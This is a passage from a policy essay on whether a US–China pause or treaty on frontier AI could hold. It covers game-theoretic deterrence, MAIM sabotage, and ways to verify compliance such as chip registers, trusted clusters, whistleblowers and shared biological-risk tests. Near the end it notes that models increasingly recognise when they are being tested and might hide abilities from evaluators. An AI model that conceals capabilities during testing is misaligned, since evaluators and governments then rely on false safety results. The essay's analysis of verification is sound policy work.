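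Most governments would find a 32 percent chance of detection uncomfortably low. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. By Gan's estimates, even at the start, when the window is longest, a 50 percent chance of detection would cost slightly more than either country gains from the pause. A government that wanted reasonable confidence of catching a breakout would need much cheaper monitoring than the main example assumes.

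### How much rests on assumptions

Gan chose most of the inputs that produce these dates, including:

- how much each country values survival and strategic control, for which Gan says there is no evidence to go on
- the cost of monitoring, the chance of catastrophe in the game and the growth of compute
- a fixed window of 12 months for the follower to answer a breakout by the leader

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The lag is within the range that CAISI and UK AISI have measured, but nobody has measured diffusion. Gan calculated its 81 percent share from the other assumptions. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates the calculation and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

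The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. The game uses lower risks than Gan's wider scenario, which has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With the wider scenario's risks, cooperation in the game can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause eventually reduces the danger enough to make the threat credible. If full-speed development instead carried only a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, avoiding a race would be worth less, and the agreement would fail almost at once.

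Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main example, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it didn't resume development until the end of the 36 months. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

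Even when monitoring is cheap enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium because neither country can do better by holding back if it expects the other to advance. Gan's model therefore shows that an agreement might hold once both governments expect compliance, but it can't explain how they would come to expect it. The regular meetings and small agreements that supporters of cooperation recommend might help build that expectation.

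### Making a pause last longer

Gan's model offers some support for export controls. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, the two countries could never reach a voluntary agreement. This is a reason not to wait for China to catch up before negotiating, even though a more equal relationship might make Beijing more willing to sign.

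Gan finds that halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. That suggests protecting American laboratories against distillation and theft could delay China's catch-up more than tighter chip controls would. However, the comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the follower learns a great deal from the leader, and chip controls matter more if Chinese developers make more of their progress themselves.

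Rules that countries adopt without an agreement can also backfire. Gan tests a limit on monthly risk that slows the leader whenever its models become too dangerous. The limit makes the leader's own development safer, but it causes most of the delay near the end, when models are most capable, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up. The chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent. American regulation wouldn't necessarily have this effect, but regulators should consider both when and how much it would slow companies down.

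An agreement could include terms that help it last longer. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 in the main example, because pausing together becomes safer and cheating less tempting. Controlling the supply of new chips, as Plan A would, should help even more. Catch-up time falls in Gan's model because compute keeps growing, so it would stop falling if compute stopped growing. The agreement would be harder to keep if both governments stopped training but kept filling data centres.

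### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A country that sees its rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. It might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If each country expects such a response, neither should find a bid worthwhile.

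Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on stopping a dangerous project in advance rather than threatening revenge after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully automated AI research the clearest red line. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier development needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have poor security, and advanced chip supply chains are fragile.

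RAND researchers objected that giving up an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If a country that tries and fails ends up no worse off than one that never tried, L is close to zero, and the deterrence condition holds only if p is close to 100 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that refusing inspections and continuing despite smaller attacks would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. Those consequences raise L, but a government that expects to dominate the world might well accept them.

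Sabotage is also unlikely to be reliable. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty to halt development, points out that a developer can restore a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about AI that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never halted it.

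Both countries would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials could mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. They could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, since DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A government that expected such a mistake might strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They also argue that red lines can work without being exact, such as the untested threshold at which a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

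That nuclear threat also weakens MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data centre might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected China to hold back for that reason, the threat of sabotage wouldn't restrain the United States.

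The danger could grow as laboratories improve their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Better hardware and algorithms would also let developers do the same work with less compute, which is easier to hide. MAIM may therefore weaken over time, as the agreement in Gan's model does. Abecassis suggests drawing red lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which a rival can observe more easily than research.

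Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair answer to some of these criticisms. A government that felt seriously threatened by a rival's AI project would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a theory of it, so discussing red lines beforehand could prevent mistakes. They also think deterrence could lead to inspections, because a country might accept them to avoid an attack. But Abecassis points out that this is circular, since the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access to a rival's projects, yet a country may not know which projects to threaten without that access. A stable version of MAIM would need much of the monitoring that a treaty would.

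MAIM offers little protection against biological misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI models skilled in virology will spread to people who want to cause a catastrophe, but MAIM is meant to deter bids for world domination, and a company that publishes a model's weights isn't making one. Sabotage would also have to come before the release, and neither country seems likely to risk a war over an open-weight model that might help a terrorist.

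Other researchers prefer to reduce what a country stands to lose. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the table for the pause, resilience would raise the −20 that a country gets when its rival advances alone and lower the 100 that the rival gains. Both governments would then risk less by pausing and gain less by cheating. Against biological misuse, resilience means measures such as vaccines and disease surveillance, which each country can build without the other's permission.

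## Whether compliance could be checked

The chance of catching a government that cheats depends mostly on what it has promised. Anyone can see a developer publish a model's weights, but training takes place inside a building, and a new research idea may exist only in a few people's heads.

### What each promise leaves behind

| Promise | Evidence an inspector could collect | What could escape notice |
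|---|---|---|
| Send a warning of a serious incident | The dated message and the reply | An incident that a government kept quiet |
| Test models before release | Test records, and the staff who ran the tests | Weak tests, or a bad result that the developer left out |
| Withhold dangerous weights | Whether the weights appear online | Copies that someone steals or shares privately |
| Cap the size of training runs | Chips, electricity use and records of computations | Runs in small data centres that nobody declared |
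| Restrict AI research | Code, research records and interviews | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |

A government that receives a warning can see that the other country complied in that case, but one that receives no warning cannot easily tell whether the other country found nothing or hid what it found. This matters less for open-weight models, because the government can test them itself. For a closed model, it would probably have to rely on a leak.

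Research is the hardest activity to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher, who also helped write the draft treaty to halt development, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret research group would eventually want a big data centre. If inspectors were already watching the big data centres, they could review the code of each training run for methods that were unknown before the restrictions began. These reviews wouldn't stop a group with a large hidden data centre, so a research ban also depends on finding chips.

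### Declaring and counting chips

Most plans for checking a limit on training start with chips, because frontier development needs thousands of them and they have few other uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Owners of large numbers of chips would declare what they had and what they used it for. Inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

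1. Did each declared computation happen as the developer described it?
2. Did it obey the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else?
4. Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if the government can easily hide an undeclared one.

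New chips are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it reached a declared data centre.

Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are probably in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could identify many of these owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. A search for the largest data centres found the sites of only 15 percent of the chips.

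Satellites can help find the others if a data centre is large enough. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centres of different sizes with the time each would need for a training run of 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty would allow. The times are based on 400 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, a realistic rate for an H100.

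| H100s or equivalent | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for the largest permitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a shipping container | 10 months |

Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce the draft treaty's limit, since a site too small for them to recognise could exceed it in a little over a month. A limit of 10^26 operations would be easier to check, because even 10,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach it, but it would allow much more capable models. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult.

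Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could show that an exported chip had left the country where its buyer was supposed to keep it. If a chip stops replying, inspectors know that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone.

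### Confirming a computation without seeing it

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. The simplest method is to look at the code, data and weights, but these are the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers have instead proposed repeating small parts of the work:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the code and data it used between one save and the next.
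2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it stops the developer from substituting another file later.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches of training at random, and a secure computer repeats them.
4. If the results closely match the saved weights, the records are probably genuine.
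5. Inspectors compare all the declared work with the electricity the chips used. If the chips used much more than the work required, they may have been doing something else.

The secure computer would be what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors provide and operate its chips, so they can trust the result. The developer controls the room and what leaves it, so the inspectors can't take a copy of the model. Only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

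Several parts of this method don't fully work yet. Researchers are still looking for reliable ways to detect forged training records, and power measurements are imprecise enough for a small computation to go unnoticed. According to Ansari, simpler software can already distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to fool it.

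Chips could instead keep the records themselves. Some already have Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests confidentially. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such security technology in 2024. A company protecting its customers can repair such flaws as they appear. They would be harder to manage in an agreement between rivals, because the government under inspection owns the chips and may have experts looking for the next flaw.

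Separate monitoring equipment avoids some of this difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but it wouldn't help them find a data centre they didn't know about.

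### Relying on people

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such employees regular private meetings with inspectors and confidentially showing them what their employer has declared, so they can report anything false. Inspectors could also interview staff who hadn't come forward and compare their answers.

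A whistleblower needs protection and perhaps a reward. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He suggests asylum for anyone who reports a secret government project, along with their whole family. Asylum seems essential for an engineer in China, who could expect to be treated as a spy for telling foreigners about a secret state laboratory. An American with a security clearance would also risk prison unless the agreement changed the law.

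Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting communications and watching for unusual purchases of chips. If they find something suspicious, an agreement could let inspectors visit at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such visits anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. But no member has ever demanded one, and such inspections won't deter much if governments are too cautious to request them.

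Relying on people may also become less effective as AI does more of the research. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers could need only a few trusted managers and many chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for verification, especially if AI can already do most research by the time an agreement begins. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts.

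### How long the missing tools would take

Governments could start with methods that need no new technology. They could declare their large data centres, allow inspections, protect whistleblowers and use the satellites they already have. Scher also lists signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way. These are cheap but would do little against a competent cheat. Governments could also post full-time inspectors, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

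Other methods are partly developed. Ansari rated 20 ways to enforce rules with hardware and judged that measuring signal delays and keeping a register of chips need engineering work but no fundamental research. Confidential testing is at the pilot stage.

The most useful technical tools would take the longest to put in place. A secure meter built into each chip could count its operations, but by one estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034, well after the 2029 agreement that Plan A envisages. That agreement would have to depend mainly on inspectors, equipment attached to existing chips, and intelligence.

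Replacing old chips would be faster, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion. They also doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit forever, because AI methods keep getting more efficient. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new AI abilities and prepare defences.

### When inspection reveals too much

Better tools wouldn't be enough if governments refused to let inspectors use them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute many failed negotiations to a conflict between two requirements. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage and would rather use it than keep the agreement.

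Suppose American officials will accept a pause only if they have at least a 40 percent chance of detecting a Chinese breakout in time. If Chinese officials think that even a 30 percent chance would require inspections that expose too many military secrets, no agreement is possible. If they can tolerate inspections that provide up to a 60 percent chance, anything from 40 to 60 percent would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

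Countries can resist arms inspections for fear that the information gathered will be used against them. Iraq is a clear example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced Washington, which invaded in 2003. Countries have had more success with limits they could check without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections.

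The severity of the conflict depends on what else is near the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman contrast factories that make nuclear material, which are large and few, with the work of turning it into bombs, which could be done at many military bases. Counting chips in a commercial data centre is more like inspecting the factories, while checking that an army has no secret AI project would require visits to military bases.

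China would probably find inspections more threatening than the United States would, because its government is more secretive, but American laboratories have better models to steal. Scher and colleagues admit that verifying their draft treaty could leak sensitive information, and at first they would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Gan's model counts the resources needed for monitoring but not the danger of exposing secrets. If that danger is large, governments could find a pause unacceptable sooner than his calculations imply, or never agree to one.

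Several designs could reduce the conflict:

- Inspectors receive only a pass or fail, or a small fixed amount of further information.
- Both countries use the same simple monitoring devices, examine the design beforehand and take some of the devices apart to look for hidden functions.
- An AI system examines the code and data, reports any violation, and then has its memory wiped. A human inspector can't forget a trade secret.
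- Owners move chips for permitted civilian work into separate buildings, away from military secrets.

Ansari recommends equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's does, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. This is a more realistic standard against a government with time and physical access. But inspectors still have to return to check for tampering, and they have to trust that the short answer they receive came from an honest test.

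### A joint rule on dangerous biological models

Suppose the two governments agree that developers must test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons, both as released and after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. If a model scores above an agreed level, its developer must withhold the weights. The rule could work like this:

1. The developer registers a fingerprint of the finished weights.
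2. Its government's testing institute runs the tests and tells the other government whether the model passed.
3. If it passed, the developer waits two weeks before publishing the weights, so that the other government can raise objections.
4. After publication, the other government checks the fingerprint and runs its own tests.

The last step is the easiest to check, because developers publish models for people to use and a secret release would defeat that purpose. If Moonshot released a new Kimi model, CAISI could download it within hours and confirm that it was the version Moonshot had registered. If CAISI's tests then showed that the model was far above the limit, the US would know that China's tests had been poor or China's report false. By then the weights would be public, so the check would be useful only for punishing the violation and discouraging others.

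The waiting period is meant to catch a dangerous model earlier, but it is useful only if the other government has some access to the model. Two weeks can be enough for a first assessment, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. But testers who use the model through the developer's own service may encounter filters, and they can't retrain the model to see what it would do without its safeguards. To do that, they would need access to the weights in a place where they couldn't copy them.

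The American institute could test Moonshot's model on a trusted cluster. The institute would put in its secret questions, Moonshot would put in the model, and both would see only whether the model passed. For a model as large as K3, the cluster would need more than sixteen H100s. Confidential Computing on H100s couldn't yet replace the cluster because, according to Ansari, it doesn't work across several of those chips at once.

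Closed American models would be harder for China to check. Their developers would keep the weights private anyway, so withholding them would not show whether anyone had tested the model. Beijing would have only an American report that the tests had taken place. It could also ask for a test in a trusted cluster, but American companies would then have to put their best models in a building that Chinese officials had helped equip. After the alarm over Mythos, Washington seems unlikely to agree to this soon.

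Monitoring chips wouldn't help much either. Baker and colleagues designed their technical methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, while a biological test might need a few dozen chips for a few days. Satellites and electricity meters can't show whether such a test took place. The best evidence would come from the testers, dated records and the fingerprint of the model they tested. Inspectors could ask the testers a short list of agreed questions, such as whether they had tested that exact file and whether anyone had changed the result. The answers would reveal little about how the model worked.

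Even a test run honestly can give the wrong result. Scher notes that evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model might hide an ability, or testers might miss it because they worded a question poorly. The agreed level should therefore leave a wide margin for abilities the testers miss.

No one can prove that a company has successfully withheld a dangerous model. Inspectors can confirm that the weights aren't on Hugging Face, but a thief may never publish what they steal. A rule against releasing such models could also require good security, which employees would be well placed to report on. Even then, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service might have a copy.

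The tests are too sensitive to share, since the questions could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to answer them wrongly while keeping the underlying ability. But if the questions stay secret, a Chinese developer can't tell whether its model failed an American test because it is dangerous or because the Americans wanted to stop a popular product. American companies would suspect the same of Chinese tests.

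CAISI and a Chinese institute could build some trust in each other's tests without sharing them. Each could run its secret questions on the same 20 open-weight models, then exchange only the scores. If both sets of questions ranked the models in much the same order, each side would have reason to think that the other was measuring something real. They could also add a shared set of harmless laboratory problems and discuss those openly. A disagreement about one model would then be easier to investigate, because they would already know how closely their results usually matched.

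Some disagreements would remain. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages, first asking for an explanation and then investigating more closely. For this rule, the developer could keep the weights private for a few more weeks while both institutes repeated their tests.
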